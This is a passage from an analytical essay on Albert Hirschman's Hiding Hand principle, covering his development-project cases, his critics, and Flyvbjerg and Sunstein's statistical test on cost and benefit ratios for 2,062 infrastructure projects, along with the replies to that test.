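Karnaphuli is the strongest of Hirschman's cases. According to later accounts, the mill made money for decades after its bamboo died, so it did recover from the crisis, and bad management forty years later doesn't change that. But those accounts don't show that the mill earned back its cost. The supply arrangements that came out of the crisis also did not last, which counts against Hirschman's idea that people keep what they learn from a crisis.

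### San Lorenzo, Uruguay and Owen Falls

The San Lorenzo project was meant to irrigate land in northern Peru. It was delayed by political change and by second thoughts about what kind of farming it should serve, which turned it into a pilot for dividing land into small family farms, with credit and technical help for people who had owned no land. Hirschman wrote that this set an entirely new pattern for Peruvian agriculture and trained administrators who could apply the lessons elsewhere. The project also turned out to need more water than its river could supply, and in 1967 there were plans to find other sources.

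San Lorenzo fits the principle less well than the paper mill does. The managers at Karnaphuli solved the problem that had surprised them, whereas officials at San Lorenzo changed their minds about the purpose of the scheme, which caused both the delay and the benefit. Hirschman claims only that the benefit made up for the losses "at least in part", so even by his own account the losses may have been larger. The pattern also didn't spread as he hoped. In 1969 a military government began a much larger land reform in Peru and put most of the redistributed land into cooperatives and other collective enterprises.

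The Uruguayan pasture project began with the long list of recommendations in the 1951 report. The government was slow to make decisions, and then the main technical task, getting legumes such as clover to grow in natural grassland, proved more complex than expected. Scientists gradually found solutions through research and practical trials, and the program applied them to a growing area. Bianchi adds that the reform made absentee landowners spend more time on their land, which helped their livestock.

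Here, as at Karnaphuli, people met an unexpected technical problem and found a technical answer. But Hirschman credits the project's survival to long-term commitment and gradual trials, which he recommended for any project likely to show its troubles early, and not to its managers having sunk too much into it to stop. He was also judging it early, since he wrote that the solutions had "now started" to make the program a success.

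Hirschman's fourth example contrasted the Owen Falls dam, which survived its lack of customers, with the Groundnut Scheme in what is now Tanzania, which was abandoned. The Groundnut Scheme was not one of the eleven projects. Hirschman had to go outside his sample to find an abandoned venture, as one would expect from how he chose the sample.

Strictly speaking, the dam was not on the list either. The project Hirschman studied in Uganda was the transmission and distribution of power from Owen Falls. He presents the lines to new customers, first in Kenya and later in smaller Ugandan towns, as the improvised remedy, but they therefore seem to be, at least in part, the project the Bank supported. By then the shortage of customers was no longer hidden, and the Bank and the board could weigh the cost of the lines against the sales they would bring. Hirschman was right that the station would last,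 and a second powerhouse opened beside it around 2000.

### The charge that he selected on success

Jeremy Adelman, Hirschman's biographer, went through Hirschman's notes from the tour. According to Adelman, a "running theme" among the project managers was that their projects had "failed", but Hirschman "tended to be more hopeful than his witnesses", and his wish for surprising, positive effects "overwhelmed what he saw and heard". Adelman also found the notes confused, because so many projects seemed to be special cases while Hirschman wanted a general account. Flyvbjerg quotes extensively from the biography to argue that Hirschman found the Hiding Hand because he was looking for it.

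The managers' verdict is awkward for Hirschman, but it isn't decisive. A manager may call a project a failure because it missed its original targets, but Hirschman's point was that such a project can still do good in ways that nobody planned. San Lorenzo might have looked like a failure to an engineer waiting for the water and a success to a family that now had a farm. To settle this, one would have to compare all the benefits, including the unplanned ones, with the cost, which Hirschman didn't do.

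Bianchi also found the source of one of the essay's ideas in the notes. Hirschman copied out more than once Marx's remark that mankind takes up only the problems it can solve, and eventually corrected it to say that people take up the problems they *think* they can solve. Bianchi takes this to mean that people often overestimate their ability to solve problems. In the published essay, Hirschman argues the opposite, that they underestimate both the problem and themselves. The corrected sentence fits either reading, since a person may think he can solve a problem because he overrates himself or because he doesn't see how hard it is.

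Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist who had done fieldwork with Hirschman, warned him about his approach. So did Walter Salant of the Brookings Institution, which published the book. Salant wrote to him privately that the analysis was one-sided because it dealt only with cases "where the difficulties and abilities to solve them were underestimated". Planners can also underestimate the difficulties and overestimate their abilities, and those are the ones who get stuck.

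Salant's objection is about which errors Hirschman looked at, and Flyvbjerg's is about which outcomes, but in practice the two objections are much the same. An observer can tell that a planner underrated his ability only when the planner solves a problem he would have thought beyond him. Anyone who collects cases of underrated ability will therefore end up with successes.

According to Flyvbjerg, Hirschman privately accepted the point and admitted that he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes" in order to show how the Hiding Hand might get cautious people to act. Flyvbjerg found no mention of this in the essay or the book. Almost thirty years later, in a preface for a new edition, Hirschman wrote that his "hidden agenda" had been "to celebrate, to 'sing' the epic adventure of development".

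Flyvbjerg concludes that Hirschman misrepresented his findings and recorded only observations that would affirm the principle. The charge of misrepresentation has some merit. Hirschman told readers in the introduction that the sample was small, that he had not audited the projects and that the chapter on the Hiding Hand was speculative, but he left out the preference that mattered most for judging that chapter.

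The second part goes too far, because the book contains a failure from the sample. The table of contents from Brookings (2016) lists a section called "Implicit Trait-Making: A Failure in Nigeria". Bianchi notes that the chapter on the Hiding Hand also briefly mentions the Nigerian railways, as a case in which the people involved could not overcome their conflicts or solve their problems satisfactorily. Flyvbjerg himself quotes Hirschman's caveat that trouble alone is not enough to produce a creative response. Hirschman later used the Nigerian railways as a starting point for *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Shippers who were unhappy with the trains could switch to trucks, so the customers most likely to complain had left, and the managers felt little pressure to improve. That suggests the Hiding Hand works only if somebody is stuck with the problem and cannot ignore it.

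Several rescues and one failure are still weak evidence of how common rescues are. *Development Projects Observed by A. O. Hirschman*, a review of the book in *The Pakistan Development Review*, described a less cheerful record in Pakistan, where, with some notable exceptions, public projects started late, ran far over their estimated costs and failed to find their expected markets. The reviewer doubted whether some of them would have been worth doing even if everything had gone to plan.

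Eleven projects would be too few to show how often ingenuity rescues a project, even if Hirschman had picked them at random. If it really did rescue four of them (the paper mill, San Lorenzo, the Uruguayan pastures and Owen Falls), the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of rescues among all projects of this kind would run from about 11 to 69 percent, which is too wide to tell whether rescues are rare or usual. Flyvbjerg concedes that no large body of data existed in the 1960s, so Hirschman might not have been able to do much better.

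### Whether a mechanism needs a representative sample

In comments on a draft of Flyvbjerg's paper, Sunstein defended his view of the Hiding Hand as a mechanism and compared Hirschman to a novelist. Adelman, commenting on the same draft, stressed that Hirschman had settled on the word "principle", in the style of the classical economists, and would have agreed that his principle does not apply in many cases. If that is right, selecting on success matters much less. A doctor can show that a drug can cause a rash with a few well-documented cases, and needs to count the patients without rashes only to say how often it happens.

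The introduction to the book supports this defence. Hirschman wrote that he wanted to ask whether features such as a project's technology or administration explained why projects fared differently, not to establish propositions about all projects, which "would almost certainly be empty". Flyvbjerg instead quotes the introduction's stated purpose of learning about "project behavior in general". He also cites Hirschman's later remark that he bristled at being called "antitheoretical". But a theory can be about mechanisms, so the remark doesn't show which kind of claim Hirschman was making with the Hiding Hand.

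"General principle" is compatible with the defence, because general need not mean frequent. Debt can ruin a company in any industry, for example, although most companies with debts survive. "Typically" is harder to reconcile with the defence, since it is a word about frequency. The eleven projects cannot support it even as a claim about why people take on new tasks, because all eleven were started. To find out whether people typically start because they have missed a difficulty, one would also have to look at rejected projects, and count how many of the started ones had sponsors who foresaw the difficulties.

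If the principle is taken as a mechanism, it needs less evidence, but Hirschman still needs at least one case in which the planners did not know about a difficulty, would have refused the project if they had known, and ended up with a project worth its full cost. Karnaphuli clearly meets the first condition and may well meet the third, but the only evidence for the second is Hirschman's opinion of what the planners would have done. It is doubtful that San Lorenzo meets the third, and the Uruguayan project was still young when he described it. He himself said that Owen Falls might be judged a poor investment. He therefore had a plausible mechanism and one fairly good illustration of it.

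### How the World Bank received the book

Hirschman and the Bank disagreed about cost-benefit analysis before he left on his tour. Bianchi writes that Hirschman's first research proposal, in 1963, expressed disbelief in the method, which the Bank's experts regarded as their main tool for evaluating projects. They valued it because it ranked projects by a single number, the rate of return. Hirschman thought it presumptuous to claim to foresee a project's costs and benefits. He softened his tone in a second version of the proposal and sharpened it again in his final report. The book came out without the Bank's official endorsement.

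Reactions to the book were mixed. Kamarck was not alone in praising the chapter on the Hiding Hand. Göran Ohlin, a Swedish economist at the United Nations, wrote that he was applying the idea to industrial development. Robert Picciotto, a vice president of the Bank, said in 1994 that the book had long inspired the Bank's project officers "because it validates their day-to-day experience". Its appeal is understandable, since project officers spend their days dealing with things nobody planned for, and Hirschman treated this as normal and coping with it as valuable work. But Picciotto also thought Hirschman had cloaked the real difficulties of development in "optimism and romanticism".

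The economists who wrote manuals for appraising projects were less pleased. Flyvbjerg names Shlomo Reutlinger, Lyn Squire and Herman van der Tak, and Ian Little and James Mirrlees among the supporters of cost-benefit analysis whom the book disappointed. They wanted standards that would give the same result for a project no matter who applied them. Hirschman offered none, and deliberately left out a checklist because he thought it would give an illusion of completeness. In 1983, Deepak Lal found his arguments "unconvincing". According to Bianchi, the development economist Paul Streeten thought him too optimistic.

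Hirschman's position in the introduction is more moderate than this quarrel suggests. He said he did not want to shelve the usual calculations. He objected that people calculated the rate of return and left everything else, which he considered a very large part of the decision, to instinct. He wanted to offer concepts for judging the rest, including whether a project's builders could cut quality without anyone noticing, or whether it would work only if hostile groups cooperated. An appraiser can use these questions alongside a rate of return. They don't depend on the Hiding Hand and even work against it, since they are meant to reveal a project's likely troubles before anyone approves it.

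The Bank began to evaluate its finished projects systematically in the early 1970s. Bianchi calls this one of the results of Hirschman's report. Alacevich, who worked in the Bank's archives, describes the collaboration as a failure because Hirschman offered the Bank a different view of projects instead of the practical advice it wanted. Both could be right if the report persuaded the Bank to evaluate its past projects but not to adopt Hirschman's view of them.

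## The malevolent Hiding Hand and the test on 2,062 projects

Long before anyone counted projects, critics pointed out that Hirschman's argument could also support the opposite conclusion. The development economist Paul Streeten, who thought Hirschman too optimistic, did so in a 1984 published comment on *A Dissenter's Confession*, a lecture in which Hirschman looked back on his own work. Streeten asked why the unexpected events should be fortunate ones, and wrote that people can respond creatively only if they have opportunities to do so. He also quoted Adam Smith's remark that most men have an "over-weening conceit" of their own abilities, whereas Hirschman's argument requires that people underestimate them.

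Streeten accepted that the learning at San Lorenzo had made up for the delays, but he contrasted that project with the Aswan High Dam in Egypt. The dam held back the silt that the Nile used to spread over the fields, so farmers needed manufactured fertilizer. Much of the electricity intended for Egyptian peasants went into making up for the damage, so the remedy used up part of the dam's benefit. Streeten suggested a Principle of the Hiding Fist, related to Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will.

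World Bank vice president Robert Picciotto suggested in 1994 that there might be "two hiding hands", one for decision makers in the right situation and one for those in the wrong situation, who would fail. There was little evidence at the time. Picciotto had tried to evaluate the Hiding Hand and concluded only that it "has its advantages as well as disadvantages". B. Cracknell, a British overseas aid official, wrote in 1984 that 200 evaluations of the government's aid projects "lend little support" to the idea, but Flyvbjerg notes that he published no data to show this.

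Sunstein wrote his foreword while Hirschman's reputation was rising again. Adelman's biography and Gladwell's article had both appeared in 2013, and Brookings was about to reissue the book as a classic. Sunstein gave the Benevolent Hiding Hand an "evil twin", the Malevolent Hiding Hand, which also conceals difficulties, but in situations where creativity doesn't emerge, emerges too late or can't save the project. He had little doubt that this had happened to countless projects, and he pointed to James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* as a catalogue of such failures. But he ended by calling Hirschman's version a "daily occurrence" that deserved celebration. He had no figures on how often either one occurs. Flyvbjerg had been collecting data on large projects for about twenty years, and he and Sunstein wrote a paper together.

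### Errors that add up

Hirschman's planner underestimates both the difficulties and his own creativity, whereas Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's planner underestimates the difficulties and overestimates his creativity. In the earlier reconstruction, a planner expected a difficulty of 20 when it was 50 and rated his problem-solving at 10 when it was worth 40, so his two errors of 30 cancelled. Suppose instead that he rates his problem-solving at 40 and it is worth only 20. The planned benefit is still 120 and the planned cost 100. He expects 120 − 100 − 20 + 40 = 40 and gets 120 − 100 − 50 + 20 = −10, a shortfall of 50, because his errors of 30 and 20 add up.

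They add that the Malevolent Hiding Hand hides the barriers to creativity as well as the difficulties. A planner who trusts his engineers to solve any problem may never ask whether they can.

They name three causes: ignorance, psychology and power. Planners are ignorant partly because nobody can know in advance how all the parts of a large project will affect each other. This would explain why cost estimates are too low, since they leave out obstacles nobody has thought of. It doesn't explain why benefits should fall short of the forecast more often than they exceed it, so the other two causes have to explain that.

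The psychological cause is the planning fallacy. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes some of the evidence. In one experiment, psychology students were asked late in the year for realistic predictions of when they would finish their honors theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. The RAND Corporation studied 44 pioneering chemical plants owned by firms such as 3M, Du Pont and Texaco. The plants cost more than twice their first estimates, and a year after start-up about half of them were producing less than 75 percent of their design capacity.

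The chemical plants are especially relevant to Hirschman's argument because their engineers were skilled, the technology was new and the owners had a strong incentive to solve problems. If creativity regularly made up for hidden difficulties, one would expect to see it there. The companies were also spending their own money, so it is harder to blame the errors on politicians deceiving taxpayers. But managers within a company compete for its budget, so deceit may still have played a part.

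The third cause, power, works through strategic misrepresentation. Investors in the Channel Tunnel had to rely on optimistic forecasts, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. In 1987 Eurotunnel, the company that built and ran the tunnel, told them that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The real cost was double the forecast. Eurotunnel's shares more than tripled before the overruns became known, then lost two-thirds of their value. They lost two-thirds of what remained when it became clear that the revenue forecasts were also too high. Flyvbjerg and colleagues remark that the misinformation served to get the project started.

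### Willie Brown and the political version

Willie Brown described the political version as an insider in a newspaper column about the San Francisco transit terminal. Flyvbjerg opens his paper in *World Development* with the column. According to Flyvbjerg, Brown said that the city had never had a real cost for its Central Subway or the Bay Bridge either. "If people knew the real cost from the start, nothing would ever be approved," Brown wrote. His remark sounds like what Hirschman said about the planners of the paper mill.

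Brown's advice to start digging and make the hole too big to abandon is deliberate lock-in, whereas Hirschman's planners become locked in unintentionally. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount that Joe Cahill did something similar in Sydney. He had work on the Opera House start before the elections and, according to Bob Carr, a later premier, told his people to make enough progress that no successor could stop it.

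But Brown leaves out the problem-solving half of Hirschman's argument. Hirschman wanted planners to discover the difficulties late so that they would be committed enough to solve them, whereas Brown wanted the public to discover the cost late so that it would be committed enough to pay. Brown's advice works even if nobody solves anything. In the reconstruction, problem-solving is then worth nothing, so a project with a planned gain of 20 and a concealed cost of 50 loses 30. It could still turn out well if its sponsors had also understated the benefits, but a politician trying to win approval has no reason to do that.

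Flyvbjerg thinks Hirschman's principle has lasted because it is politically convenient. It gives developers a reason to do what they already want to do, which is to go ahead without worrying much about the costs. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein say that it appeals to romantics, who like to think of people as creative problem-solvers who succeed in the end, and to cynics, who want to get the project started and worry about the money afterwards. This may well explain why the idea is popular, but an idea that suits developers can still be true, so Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested it.

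### How they made the claim testable

In their joint paper, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein retreat from Sunstein's view of the Hiding Hand as only a mechanism. They write that they can't entirely rule out that Hirschman would have denied offering a testable hypothesis, but they conclude that he appeared to be describing a general pattern. They rely on the word "typically" and on Hirschman's statement that the difficulties and the search for solutions "not only rescued the project but often made it particularly valuable".

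Flyvbjerg tests the claim that higher-than-estimated costs and difficulties are typically outweighed by even higher-than-estimated benefits and problem-solving abilities. Nobody has measured difficulty or problem-solving across thousands of projects, so he uses the cost ratio as a proxy for difficulties and the benefit ratio as a proxy for problem-solving. If Hirschman was right, the benefit ratio should usually be higher than the cost ratio. The joint paper acknowledges that this translation is less straightforward than it might seem, and Hirschman's defenders mainly dispute whether it is fair to him.

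The data come from what Flyvbjerg describes as the largest database of its kind. It covers eight types of project in 104 countries on six continents, dating from 1927 to 2013: dams, bus rapid transit (buses running in their own lanes), rail, tunnels, power plants, buildings, bridges and roads. No statistical agency collects such figures, so he and his colleagues gathered them one at a time from accounts, audits, questionnaires, interviews and earlier studies. They counted only construction costs, as is conventional. For benefits, they compared actual use with forecast use, such as the traffic on a road or the power from a dam, in the first year of use or as close to it as possible.

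Flyvbjerg and his colleagues considered every project they knew of for which they could get figures, then rejected about 25 percent of the cost data and 50 percent of the benefit data as not good enough. The remaining projects are not a random sample. Flyvbjerg argues that this makes his results conservative, because well-managed projects tend to keep better records and the owners of bad ones often don't release theirs. That is plausible, but he rejected a lot of data and doesn't say how those projects had performed.

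Projects abandoned halfway are missing from the test because they have no first year of use from which to calculate a benefit ratio. Their absence favors Hirschman, as it did in his own sample. But the database also contains no factories or farms. Flyvbjerg says that all but two of Hirschman's eleven projects were infrastructure too. The exceptions were the Karnaphuli paper mill, which is Hirschman's strongest case, and the livestock project in Uruguay. The test therefore provides little evidence about factories, which, unlike bridges, can change their raw materials and products.

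According to the main text of the *World Development* paper, the database has both a cost and a benefit figure for each of the 2,062 projects, but according to a note, only 327 have both. Of the rest, 1,276 have only a cost ratio and 459 have only a benefit ratio.

### What they found

The table combines Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's results for each type of project. The last column gives the share of projects whose benefit ratio was higher than their cost ratio, which is how they define a Benevolent Hiding Hand. They could calculate this share only for projects with both ratios.

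| Project type | Projects with cost data | Average cost ratio | Projects with benefit data | Average benefit ratio | Projects with both | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 1.96 | 84 | 0.89 | 78 | 18% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.42 | 4 | 0% |
| Rail | 264 | 1.40 | 74 | 0.66 | 48 | 17% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.81 | 14 | 21% |
| Power plants | 100 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.94 | 23 | 26% |
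| Buildings | 24 | 1.36 | 20 | 0.99 | 18 | 28% |
| Bridges | 49 | 1.32 | 26 | 0.96 | 16 | 38% |
| Roads | 869 | 1.24 | 532 | 0.96 | 126 | 25% |
| All | 1,603 | 1.39 | 786 | 0.9 | 327 | 22% |

On average, every type of project cost more than estimated, and none was used more than forecast. Rail projects cost 40 percent more than estimated and carried 34 percent fewer passengers than expected. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein call this combination a double whammy. The term fits rail, tunnels and dams well but fits roads less well, and roads make up more than half of the cost data and two-thirds of the benefit data. The average road carried 96 percent of its forecast traffic, so its main problem was cost, as it was for bridges and buildings.

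The authors tested the difference between the two columns with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the ratios together and checks whether one group tends to be higher than the other. If benefit ratios were as high as cost ratios, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 samples. But Hirschman's claim is about what happens within a project, and the cost and benefit figures come mostly from different projects, so the comparison can't show whether the projects with big overruns were the ones that attracted more users.

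The 327 projects with both figures are therefore the more important part of the evidence. Their average cost ratio is 1.53 and their average benefit ratio is 0.89. A test comparing the two ratios within each project rejects Hirschman's claim just as firmly. The cost ratio is higher than the 1.39 for the whole database partly because dams, which have the worst overruns, make up 24 percent of these projects but only 15 percent of all those with cost data. If each project type kept its average from the table, this change in the mix would raise the ratio from 1.39 to about 1.46, or about half of the difference.

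Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also compared project types and regions. They found only a few differences, and none was enough to support Hirschman's claim. Hirschman thought the Hiding Hand mattered most in poor countries, so one might expect projects there to do better against their forecasts than projects in rich countries. According to the paper, any such advantage was too small to change the result.

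### Whether the split is 78 to 22 or 80 to 20

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein count a project as malevolent if its benefit ratio was no higher than its cost ratio. They found that 78 percent of the 327 projects were malevolent and 22 percent were benevolent, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The percentages imply 254 malevolent projects and 73 benevolent ones. In *World Development*, Flyvbjerg gives the shares as 80 percent and one fifth, and the ratio as four to one.

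Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but it is almost certainly rounding, since both use 327 projects with the same averages. They define the malevolent case slightly differently. Flyvbjerg's own paper requires the benefit ratio to be lower than the cost ratio and doesn't mention ties, but excluding ties would make the malevolent share smaller than 78 percent, not larger. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, repeats the round figures and applies the 80 percent to all 2,062 projects, although it can only be calculated for projects that have both ratios. The more exact figures are 78 and 22 percent, for 327 projects.

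If the 327 were a random sample of large projects, the 95 percent confidence interval for the benevolent share would run from about 18 to 27 percent. "Typically" has to mean more than half, so on this definition the claim fails by a wide margin. The result is less clear for some types. Six of the 16 bridges were benevolent cases, and if the true share for bridges were half, a sample of 16 would still include six or fewer about 23 percent of the time.

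Flyvbjerg and Sunstein say in their abstract that the phenomenon Hirschman identified is "rare", and later that the data don't support it, which is too strong for something that occurs in 22 percent of projects. They are more careful when they call it a special case. They point out that a principle is supposed to apply widely, and conclude that only the Malevolent Hiding Hand deserves to be called one. Hirschman's own evidence, four rescues in eleven projects, is compatible with a true share of 22 percent.

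Even if most projects disappoint, a few great successes could in theory make up for the rest. Flyvbjerg tested this by comparing the net effects in the two groups of projects, and found that the malevolent effect was also larger overall (p = 0.001). But his data are ratios, so the comparison probably gives a short road the same weight as a huge dam. We would need the costs and benefits in money to tell whether the successes outweighed the failures.

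### What the errors do to a benefit-cost ratio

Cost-benefit analysts often divide a project's benefits by its costs and recommend building if the result, the benefit-cost ratio, is above 1. Suppose a project has expected benefits of 120 and expected costs of 100, a ratio of 1.2. If its errors match the averages in the database, its actual benefits are 120 × 0.9 = 108 and its actual costs are 100 × 1.39 = 139. The actual ratio is 108 / 139, or about 0.78, and the expected gain of 20 becomes a loss of 31. This assumes that benefits over the project's whole life fall short by the same percentage as first-year use, and that construction is the only cost.

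With average errors in the cost and benefit forecasts, a project needs a planned benefit-cost ratio of at least 1.39 / 0.9, or about 1.54, to break even. Roads need only 1.29, while rail projects need 2.12 and dams 2.20. A road with a planned ratio of 2 would still be worth building, and a planner who knew about the errors would also have approved it, so ignorance would have made no difference. A road with a planned ratio of 1.2 would lose money, and a planner who didn't know about the errors would have built it. At the average errors, ignorance doesn't help at any planned ratio, because the benefits never exceed the forecast.

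Flyvbjerg and Sunstein say that conventional methods typically overstate the benefit-cost ratio by 50 to 200 percent, depending on the type of project. Dividing the averages in the table gives an overstatement of 54 percent for all projects, 112 percent for rail and 120 percent for dams, but only 29 percent for roads and about 37 percent for buildings and bridges. They may have calculated the overstatement for each project and then averaged, which tends to give higher figures. Either way, the lower end of their range seems too high for the most common type of project in the database.

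They conclude that such ratios can be "worse than worthless", because the ratios mislead decision makers who think they are being informed. They still want to improve cost-benefit analysis rather than abandon it, by having people outside the project check the figures, shielding analysts from political pressure, and rewarding forecasters who turn out to be right. Better forecasts would not have answered Hirschman's own objection that the Bank's calculations left out much of what matters in a project.

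### Whether planners learn

Hirschman also expected planners to outgrow the Hiding Hand with experience. Flyvbjerg turns this into a second claim, that project risks will tend to fall over time. If planners learned, newer projects should have lower cost ratios and higher benefit ratios. Flyvbjerg cites Donald Schön, who studied Hirschman's ideas about learning and wrote that a theory of learning must deal with "performance that improves over time".

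He and his colleagues tested the claim on projects whose opening year they knew, the earliest from 1927 and the latest from 2011. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are if there is a trend than if there is none. They count a factor above 12 as significant and one above 150 as highly significant. They ran the test on the larger samples and again on the 327 projects with both ratios, and got different answers:

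| | Larger samples | The 327 projects with both ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | No clear trend in 1,271 projects (Bayes factor 1.70) | Cost overrun fell by about 0.5 percent a year (134) |
| Benefit ratio | Fell by 0.5 percent a year in 625 projects (799) | No trend |

In the larger samples, costs did not improve and benefits got worse. In the smaller one, which begins in 1952, benefits did not change but costs improved by half a percent a year, or about a quarter over the six decades covered. Flyvbjerg reports this improvement in the main text of his own paper but not in its conclusions, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein put it in a note. They prefer the larger samples because they have more data, which is reasonable. But a Bayes factor of 1.70 is close to 1, so the data barely distinguish between a trend and no trend. This is weak evidence that cost overruns have stayed constant, and the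 smaller sample gives some evidence that they have fallen.

The decline in benefits may largely reflect roads, which make up two-thirds of the benefit data. Within individual project types, the benefit ratio fell over time for roads, rose for power plants, and showed no significant trend for the others. Cost overruns grew for dams and shrank for rail. By region, they grew in North and Latin America and shrank in Europe and Asia. The authors warn that some of these groups are very small.

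They also looked at the gap between the two ratios within each of the 327 projects. Over the whole period, it didn't change significantly. For projects after 1980, the benefit ratio started 1.031 below the cost ratio, and the gap closed by 0.014 a year. At that rate, the benefit ratio would take 74 years to catch up. Flyvbjerg takes such slow improvement as further evidence against Hirschman, and adds that the larger samples don't confirm the improvement. But the gap did narrow, and Hirschman's second claim was that planners learn. He said faster learning would be better, but didn't claim that planners learn fast enough for benefits to overtake costs by any particular date.

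The larger problem with this test is that it doesn't follow the same planners over time. Hirschman was writing about planners who go through a difficult project and then judge the next one more maturely. The database combines one country's first railway with another's fiftieth, so the average could stay the same even if every builder improved, as long as inexperienced builders kept joining. Planners who have gained confidence may also choose harder projects, as Hirschman hoped, and harder projects are likely to have bigger overruns. Testing his claim would require comparing successive projects by the same organizations, adjusting for difficulty. Flyvbjerg's test does show that the world's builders as a whole haven't become much better at estimating, which should worry anyone who relies on experience to correct the errors.

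### The exceptions

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein say it would be easy to pick projects from the same database that seem to confirm Hirschman, and they give two examples. The light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany cost 78 percent more than estimated, but its benefits exceeded the forecast by 158 percent. The Great Belt toll bridge in Denmark cost 45 percent more than estimated, and its benefits exceeded the forecast by 90 percent. They use these cases to illustrate how misleading it is to generalize from chosen successes, as Hirschman did.

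Both cases also show how an underestimate of cost can help. Suppose the sponsors of the bridge had planned on a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2. If they had known the true cost but not the true traffic, they would have calculated 1.2 / 1.45, or about 0.83, and decided not to build. The actual ratio would have been 1.2 × 1.90 / 1.45, or about 1.57, so building would have been the right decision.

But the rescue came from unexpected customers, as in Sawyer's cases. Neither paper describes the builders of the bridge or the railway inventing anything in response to trouble. Karlsruhe's engineers had the clever idea of running city trams on main-line railway tracks so that passengers didn't have to change, but that was the plan from the start. The forecasters may have just underestimated how many people would use it. The same uncertainty applies to the rest of the 73 benevolent projects, since a benefit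 ratio measures how many people came but doesn't explain why. The share of projects in which ingenuity made up for a hidden difficulty by raising the benefits could therefore be well below 22 percent. Ingenuity that lowered the final cost without bringing in more users would be hard to detect in these figures.

The balance may be different outside construction. Sunstein had overseen the review of federal regulations in the Obama White House, and he and Flyvbjerg write that in American regulation the malevolent version is about as common as the benevolent one. When a new rule requires companies to cut pollution, for example, they sometimes find an unexpectedly cheap way to comply, so the rule costs less than estimated. The studies they rely on are small, and found errors in both directions but no systematic bias. They credit this partly to the analysts' technical competence and partly to their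 working at some distance from politics while still having to answer to the public. Another reason may be that companies can keep looking for cheaper methods for years after a rule takes effect, whereas most of the money for a bridge is spent by the day it opens.

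## The replies to the test and Flyvbjerg's answer

*Social Research* published both Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's paper and a comment on it. *World Development* followed in March 2018 with three replies to Flyvbjerg's own paper and his answer to them. Two of his critics concede that Hirschman had too little evidence for the Hiding Hand, but dispute whether Flyvbjerg had refuted it.

### Whether the idea can be tested

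The comment in *Social Research* does not address the statistics. Its author considered the Hiding Hand a *petite idée*, a small insight, and thought that Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had treated it as an affront to rational planning. The author objected that they saw only two hands, one benevolent and one malevolent, when planners cope with incomplete information in more ways. For example, planners may know about an obstacle at the start, not know about it, or prefer not to know.

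The argument should treat preferring not to know as a separate case. Suppose the canal company could pay a geologist to test the rock along the route, and the directors decline because a bad report would end the project. They aren't lying about the cost, since they don't know it, but they are to blame for not knowing. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's cost ratios can't distinguish these directors from directors who were surprised by the rock. If the comment is right, the number of disappointing projects stays the same but the remedy changes, because a funder could require a survey before approving the canal. In 2018 Flyvbjerg replied only to the critics in *World Development* and did not address this point.

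Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, objects to judging an idea like Hirschman's by a large sample. He sees the Hiding Hand as an unconscious disposition in which project managers start out believing they are prepared for every difficulty, overlook some, and have to deal with them when they arise. He argues that Flyvbjerg ignored the context of the idea and its connection to the rest of Hirschman's work. Flyvbjerg reports that Lepenies's evidence includes the rescue of the Karnaphuli paper mill and Hirschman's stated dislike of general principles.

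If Lepenies is right, Flyvbjerg's significance tests have no bearing on the Hiding Hand. But Lepenies's version of the idea is only that people overlook difficulties and later have to face them, which implies nothing about whether they end up better off. One would expect the cost overruns in all eight of Flyvbjerg's project types from either this version or the planning fallacy. Hirschman also thought unsuspected ingenuity would make up for the difficulties, and Flyvbjerg disputes that part.

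Flyvbjerg answers that Lepenies has confused two uses of theory. Hirschman distrusted theories used as recipes for running a society, but he had no quarrel with theories that explain things. This distinction doesn't show that Hirschman meant the Hiding Hand as a claim about frequency, but Lepenies had once come close to treating it as one. In a 2008 article that Flyvbjerg quotes, Lepenies wrote that people carry out development projects in the first place because the Hiding Hand exists.

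Flyvbjerg also points out that his critics contradict one another. Lavagnon Ika, who wrote the longest of the three replies, had believed nobody could test the principle, but changed his mind while working on it. Lepenies still denies that it is testable. Flyvbjerg thinks the disagreement weakens their case, but the first test of a testable principle can still be a poor one.

The replies also contradict one another about the Karnaphuli paper mill. Lepenies treats it as a success, while Ika calls it "a disastrous development failure". Flyvbjerg sides with Ika and adds that several more of Hirschman's successes turned into failures shortly after he finished his study. That timing is wrong for at least the mill, which made money for decades before it collapsed. Flyvbjerg's own convention counts use in the first year, so a collapse decades later would not lower the mill's benefit ratio.

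### Benefits that come late or somewhere else

In *The Hiding Hand*, Room (2018) accepts that Hirschman presented his argument "less than well", but thinks that Flyvbjerg dismissed it too quickly and that much of it remains valuable when read with Hirschman's other work. He also accuses Flyvbjerg of recognizing only theories testable on large sets of numbers. Flyvbjerg replies that he had defined a theory as any system of ideas that explains a situation, and that he used numbers because Hirschman wrote about what people "typically" do. The 2016 paper does give that definition, in a note.

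Room's other objection is more serious. Flyvbjerg counted only the direct costs and benefits of each project, but Hirschman had argued in *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958) that a project may matter most for the further investments it sets off, through what he called linkages. A paper mill buys caustic soda, which may make a chemical plant worth building, and its cheap paper may bring new printers into business. Neither would show up in the mill's output. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, similarly objects that a test should cover a project's costs and benefits over its whole life, including unintended effects. If Room and Ika are right, Flyvbjerg's benefit ratios are too low, and some of the projects he counted as malevolent were worth their overruns.

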